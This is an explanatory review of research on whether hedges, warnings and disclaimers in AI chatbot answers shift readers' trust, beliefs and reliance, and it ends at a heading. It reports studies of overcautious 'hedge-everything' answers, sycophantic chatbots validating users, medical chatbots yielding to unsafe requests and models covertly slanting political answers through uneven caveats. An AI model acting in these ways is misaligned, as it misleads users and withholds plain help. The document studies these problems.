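# Do Caveats and Hedges in AI Answers Change What Readers Believe?

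## What counts as a caveat, and what it means to shift a belief

A caveat is any wording that limits, qualifies or warns about a claim. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude put caveats in many of their answers, and the companies that run them add notices elsewhere on the screen. The usual justification is that caveats lead readers to put less weight on claims that may be wrong. Researchers in linguistics, risk communication, psychology and human-computer interaction have tested whether this happens, though they have often used the same term for different measurements.

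Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether magnesium tablets will stop the leg cramps that wake them at night. This invented answer contains four kinds of caveat:

> Magnesium tablets probably won't stop your cramps. Some small trials found fewer cramps in pregnant women who took them, but trials in older adults found little or no difference. If you still want to try them, it's better to follow the dose on the packet, because chatbots sometimes get doses wrong. This is general information and not medical advice.

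The word "probably" is a hedge, a caveat inside a sentence that marks a particular claim as uncertain. "I'm not sure, but" is also a hedge. The sentence that opens with "It's true that" contains a concession, which grants a point to the other side of an argument. The remark about doses is a warning, a notice that names a specific danger. A line telling people with kidney disease that magnesium can build up in their blood would also be a warning, but about the tablets rather than the answer. The last sentence is a disclaimer, a fixed notice about the system or the text as a whole, so it would read the same under an answer about headaches.

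The number of caveats researchers find depends on what they count as one. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. Only about 1% of the outputs from 2025 carried a medical disclaimer, but the researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as one. A looser definition would very likely have given a higher figure. Still, the low count fits the results of a separate test of five chatbots on 250 health questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the answers in that test were confident and had few caveats of any kind.

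An answer can contain many caveats and still mislead the reader. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests how chatbots respond when patients press them to agree with something unsafe. Many of the unsafe answers mentioned a risk or recommended professional care, then gave conditional permission, dosing advice or reassurance about putting off treatment. Counting the cautious phrases in such an answer reveals little about the advice a patient takes from it.

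### Why AI answers contain caveats

Language models learn by predicting human text, and careful human writers hedge a great deal. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), which used an AI model for classification, found hedges in nearly all research articles from most fields. But models do not necessarily hedge at the same rate as people. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that "performed" hesitancy, roughly tentative phrasing with no real doubt or evidence behind it, was about twice as dense in AI text as in human text. Human experts and non-experts had almost the same density. In persuasion tasks, however, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that the human persuaders used hedging terms about 40% more often than the AI models.

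After that first stage, developers train models on ratings of their answers, and some ratings reward caution directly. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses grading rules written by physicians into 29 general criteria. An AI judge adds a point for each desirable criterion an answer meets and subtracts one for each undesirable criterion it meets. The average becomes the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. One criterion fails any answer that gives a definite diagnosis without caveats when the information needed for a diagnosis is missing. Others reward answers that suggest consulting a healthcare provider or state a medication's risks. Another penalizes long and redundant answers, which limits how much caution the scheme rewards.

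Other ratings penalise hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, which score answers during training as a stand-in for human judges. It compared the scores for plain answers with those for the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the answer was wrong, all five models tended to score the plain version higher, although the hedged version should have scored higher. The hedge also made the models worse at picking out correct answers, reducing their accuracy by 22.6% on average. How much a finished model hedges therefore depends partly on which reward models its developer chose.

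Commercial pressure may also lead companies to drop caveats. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so increases use. Developers also write rules about caveats. For example, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty without giving "hedge-everything" help. Some caveats do not come from the model. A company writes a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" once, and the interface shows it beside right and wrong answers alike.

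### Four outcomes that studies often blur

A source rating is how trustworthy, expert or objective a reader says the writer or system is. Belief in a claim is how likely the reader thinks the claim is to be true, for example that magnesium does little for cramps. An attitude to an issue is the reader's broader support for or opposition to something, such as tighter rules on supplement advertising. Reliance means acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own, for example by not buying magnesium tablets.

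These can change separately. Suppose 200 people with cramps read the magnesium answer, and a randomly chosen half also see a banner reading "This chatbot often makes medical mistakes". The results below are invented.

| Outcome | Measure | No banner | Banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source rating | Trustworthiness of the chatbot, 1 to 7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Belief in the claim | Judged chance that magnesium does little for cramps | 71% | 70% |
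| Attitude to an issue | Support for tighter rules on supplement advertising, 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Reliance | People who bought no magnesium in the next month | 64 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

The people who saw the banner trust the chatbot less but still believe what it told them. They may have found the claim plausible on its own or heard something similar from a pharmacist, and giving a chatbot a lower rating on a questionnaire takes little effort. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have reported that the banner worked. Belief and reliance can also differ, since a person may accept that magnesium probably does nothing and buy it anyway because it is cheap and they are tired.

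People's trust in AI can differ from how much they rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who took part in interviews and think-aloud sessions trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI more, largely for social reasons. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude from a review of 22 experiments that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Trust is a perception, while reliance can be observed case by case. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A caveat that made readers reject all advice would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a fall in reliance does not prove that the caveat helped.

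Chat logs alone cannot fill the gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users type next but mostly don't show what users privately believe or later decide.

### Doubting, checking and acting

There are several steps between reading a caveat and behaving differently. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026), a research review, sets them out for chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital, and for their hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements. The review defines skepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking the response against another source, and the review separates attempted from successful verification because a person can check and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the response affects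 the person's decision.

Suppose the chatbot had recommended a magnesium dose ten times too high. A reader who sees the warning about doses might suspect the figure, look up the right one and take less. But any of these steps can fail. She might suspect the figure but not check it, or check it on a forum where someone repeats the same wrong dose. She might find the correct dose but decide that more must be better. Or she might reject the whole answer without checking anything, in which case she is protected this time but doesn't learn which part was wrong.

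Most experiments measure only the end of this sequence. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, all of which examine reliance. Six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a warning fails to change decisions, researchers usually cannot tell whether readers never doubted the answer or doubted it but did nothing.

General warnings that errors are possible had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one trial, the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice did not change how much medical students followed diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false statements they read. Source citations and descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that citations make checking easier while failure descriptions help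 people find the error, though no study in the review tests whether the two work in these different ways. Few of the studies involved a real organisation's chatbot, so the findings apply to such chatbots only by analogy.

People can also check an answer without doubting it. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of survey participants said they always verify factual content from chatbots, and many described this as a habit rather than a reaction to distrust. These are self-reports, so participants may have overstated how often they check. In a randomised survey of older Chinese adults, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a set of safety notices raised the intention to verify, but the study used screenshots, so it could not test whether that intention would last.

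A reader has to notice a caveat before it can shift a belief. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot meant to persuade them reduced persuasion, and 79.1% of those who saw this disclosure remembered it afterwards. Recall was higher, at 97.8%, for a plain label identifying the chatbot as AI. But 29.5% of people in the group with no label also reported seeing one, so some of the apparent recall was probably guesswork.

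### How to read the results

Whether a caveat "had no effect" depends a good deal on how precisely the researchers measured. For example, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no banner. A second read that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read the same warning plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

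The researchers randomly assigned which banner each person saw. People who seek out warnings probably differ from people who skip them, for instance in how cautious they are, so comparing those two groups would confuse the effect of the warning with the effect of caution. Random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups then differ by more than chance would normally produce, the banner is the likely cause.

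To compare results across different scales, researchers often report a standardised difference called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average with the label − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If it is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, then *d* = −0.2 means a drop of 0.3 points. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whether positive or negative. In this experiment, the third group's banner lowered moral trust in the chatbot (*d* = −0.18). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the banner falls at about the 43rd percentile of people who saw no banner.

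Any such figure is an estimate from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated so that if researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. The estimated effect of the fourth group's banner on participants' belief that they were in the right in their conflict was −0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.02. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The *p*-value was 0.11, which means that if the banner had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11 times in 100.

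The banner may still have had an effect, because the interval includes both zero and −0.15, the smallest reduction that Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance was worth caring about. By their preset rule, the result on this outcome is inconclusive. The experiment is more informative about people's willingness to repair the conflict. The same banner's interval for that outcome ran from −0.12 to +0.09, which excludes an improvement of 0.15.

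Two effects also don't necessarily differ just because only one of them is significant. The fourth group's banner changed ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by −0.11 (significant) and belief in being right by −0.09 (not significant), but these estimates are nearly the same size. Showing that the banner changed the source rating more than the belief would require a direct test of the difference between the two effects.

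The width of these intervals depends mostly on the number of participants. With *n* people in each of two groups and a small effect, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(2/*n*) on either side of the estimate. That is 0.11 for groups of 650, about the size used here, and 0.28 for groups of 100. So researchers who find *d* = −0.1 with 100 people per group cannot tell whether the caveat had no effect or lowered belief by 0.3.

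## Four views of what caveats do

Researchers and AI companies disagree about caveats partly because they have different kinds in mind. A psychologist who doubts that warning banners work and a developer who wants hedges on uncertain answers can both be right. But they also disagree about how readers respond to caveats.

### Hedges help readers discount doubtful claims

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers can't easily tell them apart by the prose. In 2023 a lawyer submitted a court brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) give this as an example of over-reliance in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They study a remedy that many researchers have called for, which is to have the system say in its answer that it may be wrong when that is the case. Explanations, another common remedy, often fail to reduce over-reliance and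 sometimes increase it.

A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" is less precise than a percentage, but people tend to find words more natural, and even experts often misread numerical and visual displays of uncertainty. A hedge is also part of the sentence people are already reading, while they might overlook a note at the side of the screen. Readers who notice the uncertainty may then think harder. Kim and colleagues cite a house-valuation experiment by Prabhudesai and others, in which charts of a system's uncertainty made people slow down and reason analytically.

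All this depends on targeting, which means how reliably a chatbot hedges its wrong claims and not its right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. It hedges 24 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones. A hedged answer then has a 77% chance of being wrong (24 of 31), and an unhedged answer has a 9% chance (6 of 69). Now suppose the chatbot hedges half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones. The chance of error is 30% with or without a hedge, so the hedge contains no information, and a reader who discounts hedged answers discounts half of the right ones. These numbers are invented, but the second case is a real concern because Kim and colleagues cite research in which models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly.

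Hedges could also backfire. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure" may seem more human or more open about its limits, and either impression could lead readers to trust it too much. In marketing research, Oba and Berger found that the most persuasive hedges suggest a high likelihood ("probably" rather than "possibly") or take a personal perspective ("I feel like" rather than "It feels like"). Kim and colleagues therefore want developers to test the exact wording on users before release. In their experiment, first-person hedges made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately, while impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

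### Warnings lower trust but leave the influence in place

State legislators in California and New York have considered bills on AI companions, and warning labels are among the measures under discussion. The assumption behind such labels is that people who know about a danger can resist it. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this holds for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

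The argument starts from a difference between flattery and misinformation. Someone who learns that a claim about magnesium is doubtful can set it aside. But if a chatbot assures a woman that she was right to shout at her sister, the claim is about her, and she probably wants it to be true. Research on flattery between people suggests that it can still affect the recipient's behaviour after they recognise it as insincere.

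Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why their banners changed ratings of the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. A warning may affect how people judge the system when they stop to think about it, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. Neither sycophancy banner reduced those feelings. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that they are being flattered themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. And a warning might make people think they understand how the system works, a belief that other researchers have linked to greater reliance on AI advice. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

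If this view is right, warnings can do harm by making people feel protected when they aren't. A user who has rated the chatbot as less objective may believe she has already corrected for its flattery. A legislature may treat the warning label as a solution and not require changes to the model. Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the model, for instance so that it offers several perspectives or asks questions before validating the user.

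The argument has two limits. First, people who saw the sycophancy warnings said they were less likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. If they acted on that, the warnings would reduce their total exposure, even though each conversation influenced them as much as before. Second, the argument is about notices that describe a system's general behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checkers' labels on particular false posts have reduced belief in those posts, and they leave open whether a line such as "may make mistakes" fails in the same way as their banners.

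### Caveats persuade when they fall mostly on one side

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can favour one side without openly taking a position, through selective caveats, uneven moralising or a higher burden of proof. They call this covert political bias and introduce it with the sentence "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims." Swapping the two halves makes the speaker come off better without changing the facts.

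They define bias as inconsistency. A person who dislikes all animals equally is not biased against cats, and a model that criticises all politicians equally harshly is not biased against any of them. A model is biased if it criticises one party's politicians plainly but adds "but many experts disagree" to every criticism of the other party's, even if experts do disagree each time. A neutral name for this pattern is "uneven caveating", which means adding more or stronger caveats to one side of a dispute than to the other.

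A reader who sees one answer has almost no chance of spotting this kind of slant. Suppose a model adds a concession to 70% of its answers in favour of gun control and to 50% of its answers in favour of gun rights. Each concession looks reasonable on its own, and both kinds of answer often contain one. In ten answers on each side, a reader might count seven concessions against five, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −22 to +62 percentage points. With 200 answers on each side, the interval narrows to between 11 and 29 points, and the slant is clear. Ordinary users don't collect 200 answers, so Phan and colleagues look for the pattern with paired prompts, which make the same request about opposing political sides.

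The evaluation scores answers on whether the framing is even across each pair and on whether each answer is helpful. A model that fills every political answer with caveats does well on evenness and badly on helpfulness, while a model that argues one-sidedly for whatever the user asked for has the opposite problem.

The difficult part of this view is deciding when two topics are true counterparts. If one side of a dispute makes more false claims, a model that places its caveats accurately will hedge that side's claims more often. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, an assistant should give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI's sample argument that Stalin was a good leader opens with a concession that his regime killed millions, while its sample argument for limiting buildings to three storeys has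 no concession, a difference few people would call bias. Matching prompts by their form cannot settle whether the two sides deserve the same caveats, so someone has to judge each pair.

### Can influence be manipulation if nobody intended it?

Phan and colleagues write that models "covertly manipulate user opinion". In everyday speech, manipulation usually implies intent. A slant in caveats could arise without anyone intending it, for example from a model's training text or from raters who rewarded extra care on certain topics. A developer might also add a caveat to protect a religious minority from hostility, without considering how readers vote.

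There is still a case for calling uneven caveats manipulation. Their effect on a reader is the same whether or not anyone intended it, and part of what people dislike about manipulation is that they can't see it and so can't argue back. Developers can also measure the slant. If a company runs paired prompts, finds that its model caveats one side more without good reason, and releases it anyway, lack of intent is a poor excuse.

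On the other hand, if every unnoticed and unintended influence counts as manipulation, then so does the order of stories in a newspaper, and the word no longer distinguishes a propagandist from a careless editor. "Manipulation" also implies an effect on readers, but Phan and colleagues use AI judges to score the text of answers, and a slanted answer may not change what readers believe.

OpenAI's rule against steering users depends partly on intention. It forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" and lists selective emphasis as one way of steering. A slant without an agenda would arguably not break this rule. But OpenAI separately requires models to describe significant views fairly, which a model can fail to do by accident.

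Persuasion doesn't have to be intended, since an article can persuade people of something its author never meant to argue. It seems reasonable to call uneven caveats persuasive if experiments show that they change readers' opinions, and to keep "manipulation" for cases where someone wanted the effect or knew about it and let it continue.

### Most caveats are a cost

A disclaimer that appears under every answer, like a hedge placed at random, can't help readers tell a good answer from a bad one. It takes time to read, and someone who has seen it fifty times will probably skip it and may skip a more useful warning beside it. It can also be insulting, since most adults know that a chatbot is not their doctor. On this view, developers should cut a caveat unless it gives readers information they can use.

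AI companies have written much of this into their rules. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models to avoid "excessive hedging", such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", along with needless disclaimers, repeated apologies and reminders that the assistant is an AI. It says these "reduce the efficiency of the interaction, and users may find them condescending". If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, OpenAI wants the model to reply "Yes, of course they should!" and counts it as a violation to call this a complex question with many perspectives.

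The same document requires caveats elsewhere. If a user reports getting dizzy on standing up, the model may not simply reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing). The acceptable answer presents this as the typical explanation, mentions other possible causes and describes when to see a doctor. For legal, medical and financial advice, OpenAI wants a concise disclaimer that the assistant is not a professional, a suggestion to consult one, or both. But if a user asks about buying shares, a reply that offers only the disclaimer is also a violation.

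OpenAI's examples don't always make clear which caveats are useful. In one, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, without suggesting any plan to build it. The approved answer calculates the volume, then adds that explosives can involve serious safety risks, which seems unlikely to tell the user anything new.

OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and again in August 2026. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI lists two changes from August, a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false premises. It lists no change to the rule on excessive hedging, though it also mentions small changes without describing them. In the March 2026 notes, OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, uses fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and attributes the update to user feedback. Such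 feedback can show that people find caveats annoying, but not whether they believe more false answers without them.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues similarly oppose "hedge-everything" help. Neither company promises that its models always comply. OpenAI describes its document as partly a target for future behaviour, and Anthropic accepts that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution's ideals.

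### What the rules assume about readers

A rule about when to hedge contains a prediction about how people will respond. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to do so more explicitly when the model is less sure or a mistake would do more harm. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

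The ranking implies a threshold for hedging. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong. Let *C* be the cost of hedging an answer that turns out to be right, and *B* the benefit of hedging one that turns out to be wrong. Hedging is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is nine times *C*, the model should hedge whenever the chance of error is above 10%. If they are equal, it should hedge only above 50%. OpenAI ranks the outcomes but gives no values for *B* and *C*, which depend on how readers respond to hedges. If people act on hedged wrong answers as readily as on confident ones, *B* is close to zero and hedging is almost never worthwhile, however uncertain the model is. If they reject good answers because of a "probably", *C* is large.

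OpenAI also tells models to avoid percentages by default and use conversational phrases. Models should say "I'm not sure" when they have no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when they have a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. This works only if readers take "I think" as a sign of possible error, and many people say it just to be polite. When much of an answer is uncertain, OpenAI lets the model put the qualification near the relevant part or at the end, which suggests that either position works.

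Putting caveats on some claims may also change how readers judge the claims without them. If a model hedges only when it has reason to, readers may reasonably treat its unhedged claims as safer. In the invented example above, they would mostly be right, but 6 of the 69 unhedged answers were still wrong, and those six might look more reliable than if the model had never hedged. Cutting needless caveats strengthens this impression, whether or not the model's accuracy justifies it.

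### Where the views conflict

These views are largely compatible because they concern different caveats and different outcomes. In the magnesium answer, "probably" might make readers less certain that the tablets are useless. A banner about medical mistakes might change only what they think of the chatbot, and the line about general information might have no effect and could be removed. If the same chatbot regularly warned about doses of supplements but rarely about those of prescription drugs, its users might come to favour prescription drugs, even though every warning was sensible.

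But some of the claims are in tension. If caveats never affect belief, uneven caveats can't tilt opinion by changing what readers believe, and the objection to them is mainly one of fairness. If honest hedges do lower belief in the claims they mark, hedges that fall mostly on one party's claims should do the same, so people who rely on hedges to inform readers have good reason to worry about slant. Developers who want to cut caveats need to know which ones were effective, since a caveat that users find tiresome may still have stopped some of them from acting on a wrong answer.

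The disagreements come down to questions that experiments can address:

- Do hedges lower belief in the claim they mark, and do they do so more when the claim is wrong?
- Does a general notice about a chatbot affect belief in anything it writes, or only the chatbot's ratings?
- When some claims carry a caveat, do readers become more confident in the claims that don't?
- Does it matter whether a caveat comes before the claim, inside it or at the end of the answer?
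- Do AI models put more caveats on one political side than the other, once any difference in the evidence is taken into account?
- If they do, do readers' opinions move, and by how much?

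## How hedges by human writers affect credibility and belief

Most of what researchers know about hedges comes from studies of human speakers and writers, such as trial witnesses, scientists and journalists. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether hedging makes a person less credible, partly because "hedge" covers several quite different habits of speech.

The linguist George Lakoff made "hedge" a technical term in a 1972 paper about categories. "A robin is sort of a bird" sounds wrong because a robin is a typical bird, while "a penguin is sort of a bird" sounds about right. Lakoff concluded that a sentence can be true to a degree and that some words change the degree. For example, "sort of" loosens a category, while "strictly speaking" tightens it. Neither phrase has to express doubt, since someone who knows a lot about penguins may still call one "sort of a bird".

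Later researchers mostly used "hedge" to mean wording that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim. The linguist Ken Hyland separated lexical hedges, which are single words or phrases such as "might", from discourse-based hedges, which are whole sentences about the limits of the evidence. "The trial had only 40 participants, so the result may not be reliable" is a discourse-based hedge. Unlike a bare "might", it gives readers a reason for doubt that they can weigh, and it suggests that the writer has thought about how the study could be wrong.

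### "Powerless" speech in court

In the 1970s the anthropologist William O'Barr and his colleagues recorded trials in North Carolina. They noticed that some witnesses hedged often, hesitated, spoke very politely and often used words like "very" and "so". The researchers called this style powerless because it was most common among people of low social standing. They then had participants hear or read the same testimony in either the powerless style or a more direct one. Participants generally found the direct witness more credible.

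On this basis, hedging should reduce credibility. But the powerless testimony differed from the direct version in several ways, so the experiments can't show how much of the loss came from hedges like "I think" and how much from hesitations like "um". Witnesses are also a special case because they report what they saw. If a witness says a car was "sort of" speeding, a juror may wonder whether she was paying attention.

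A later experiment by Durik and others looked at hedges alone. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) report in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* that colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave people a worse impression of the writer, but only if those people scored low on scientific reasoning. Professional hedges such as "may" did not have this effect.

### Scientists who state their own limitations

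*How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing, risk perceptions* notes that the communication researcher Jakob Jensen suggested scientific hedging could be a form of powerless language. His own experiment suggested otherwise. In *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) gave 910 undergraduates one of five news articles about cancer research. One was about whether lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes, can prevent prostate cancer. The articles expressed no uncertainty, a little or a lot, and the doubts came either from the scientists who did the study or from scientists unconnected to it.

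Students rated both the scientists and the journalists as more trustworthy when an article contained more uncertainty and the study's own scientists expressed it. Their ratings of expertise did not change. This may be because scientists gain from strong results, so a scientist who plays down her own finding seems honest, while an outsider's criticism tells readers nothing about the scientist's honesty. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a consistent finding by Steijaert and others that stating uncertainty raised trust in scientists by making them seem less biased.

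Later studies have only partly reproduced the gain. When Ratcliff, Jensen and others repeated the experiment in shopping malls with four articles, hedging by the scientists who did the reported research made the journalists more credible but not the scientists. Zhang, in *Conflicting health-related scientific evidence in news reports*, tested hedging in stories about contradictory findings, and Gretton and Mastroianni cite this as evidence that hedging about health doesn't generally seem to reduce trust. Wang (2021), in *The effects of lexical and discourse-based hedging in news stories*, compared both kinds of hedge in stories about cancer screening and treatment, and neither significantly affected readers' beliefs or their trust in cancer scientists.

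Hedging sometimes lowers trust. In a German study that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, people trusted a scientist less for hedging an estimate of how common long COVID was. But the scientist had called the 13% figure "of limited significance", which comes close to telling readers to ignore it. Even then, ratings of the scientist's integrity, benevolence and competence stayed the same. On the whole, scientists who state the limitations of their work seem to lose little trust, though they may not gain any.

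A hedge may also limit the loss of trust when later evidence is less favorable than the original claim. Batteux and others told people how effective a COVID-19 vaccine was, with or without mentioning uncertainty, then showed them evidence that it worked less well than stated. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had read the uncertain version. An experiment that measures trust only once would not detect this benefit.

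Jensen's main result concerns source ratings, so it doesn't settle whether readers became less sure that lycopene prevents cancer. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a follow-up by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues with 1,082 people and four news stories, found that hedged stories left readers less fatalistic about cancer. Fatalism is roughly the feeling that nothing a person does will make a difference, which is a much more general belief than the claims the stories hedged.

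### Uncertainty around a number

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust in a claim separately from trust in its source. In the first of their four online experiments, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. A control group read only this estimate, a second group also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

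The sentence lowered trust in the number considerably (*d* = −0.75) and trust in the report's writers a little (*d* = −0.28). The range had no significant effect on either. Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the results of all four experiments, which had 4,249 participants between them:

| Outcome | Sentence saying the number is uncertain (*d*) | Numerical range (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 0.88 | 0.43 |
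| Trust in the number | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Trust in the source | −0.21 | −0.03 |

Trust in a number is close to belief in a claim, so here the caveat affected belief more than it affected the source rating. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that banners about flattery affect the source rating more than they affect belief.

The verbal hedge may damage trust more than the numerical range because it sets no limit on the error. The unemployment range extended less than 5% either side of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" lets readers imagine a much larger error. But the size of the uncertainty mattered surprisingly little. In the second experiment, readers found the number about equally uncertain whether it could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. In the third, a news article reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and even that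 wide range did not significantly reduce trust. Readers apparently noticed that there was uncertainty without taking in how much. The experiments did not involve AI, but they cast some doubt on OpenAI's rule that models should hedge more explicitly when they are less sure, because readers may not notice the difference.

Some hedging words had no effect. People who read "an estimated 116,000" did not think the figure was more uncertain than people who read "116,000" did. Journalists use "estimated" so often that readers may no longer notice it.

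The fourth experiment used a more divisive topic, net migration from the EU to the UK. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but the caveats affected them about as much as they affected everyone else.

Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a live article about the labour market. Some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and some saw the estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19), but neither the range nor the word "estimated" affected trust in the figure or in the statisticians. This suggests that real news articles can include ranges without reducing trust, but it is weak evidence about verbal caveats, because the BBC article did not include the explicit sentence that had lowered trust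 in the earlier experiments.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that supports the finding about ranges. The 10,519 participants saw COVID-19 statistics. Adding a range may have slightly lowered their trust in the number but made no difference to their trust in the source.

It is reasonable for people to trust an official count a little less after learning that it is an estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that many people had probably never thought of the unemployment figure as uncertain.

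### "Statins reduce", "statins reduced" and "statins might reduce"

Writers can also limit a claim without expressing doubt. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of reporting a finding. A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The past-tense version reports only what happened in the study. The hedged version adds "might" or "the study suggests that".

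The experiment had 432 human participants, 192 laypeople and 240 with graduate or professional degrees. Each rated 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Compared with generics, hedged conclusions scored 0.30 points lower on how widely they applied and 0.14 points lower on credibility. Past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower on how widely they applied but 0.05 points higher on credibility. A scientist who wants to discourage overgeneralisation could therefore avoid losing some credibility by writing "reduced" instead of "might reduce".

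These effects are small, and the gain of 0.05 is too small to matter much in practice. Peters and colleagues also averaged the human ratings together with 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople responded less to the wording than psychologists did. Switching from a generic to the past tense reduced perceived generality by 0.49 points more among psychologists than among laypeople, and switching to a hedge reduced it by 0.17 points more. A psychologist who softens a sentence for the public may therefore overestimate how much the public will notice.

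Peters and colleagues found that people rated hedged conclusions as less credible but still preferred a hedge when asked how best to report a typical finding. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic. Many disliked "might", and one objected that a writer "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Peters and colleagues think this dislike may explain the mismatch. But four of every six hedged conclusions used "suggests" and two used "might", and the main analysis combined them, so it can't show which wording lowered credibility.

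### Vague wording in false claims

In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Li and Fu (2026) tested whether vague wording affected how often 182 Chinese university students rejected false claims. They took five claims that an official Chinese fact-checking site had debunked and replaced named sources with phrases such as "some experts", exact numbers with words such as "several", or both. Students rejected 55% of the claims with specific sources and numbers, 67% with vague numbers, 74% with vague sources and 77% with both.

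Li and Fu call both changes hedging, but they differ from "probably" or "I'm not sure". "Some experts" hides the source without expressing doubt about the claim. The students may simply have reacted to the absence of the evidence that a named institute or an exact figure seems to provide. If so, specific details make false claims more convincing, which is worrying when an AI answer includes an invented citation.

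Because all five claims were false, the experiment can't show whether vague wording helps people tell true from false or just makes them suspicious of everything. Students also judged each claim before saying whether they would share it, which probably made them think harder about accuracy than they would on social media. Even so, the vague versions did not lead to enough extra rejections to detectably reduce willingness to share overall, though students were less willing to share claims they had rejected.

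### How likely is "likely"?

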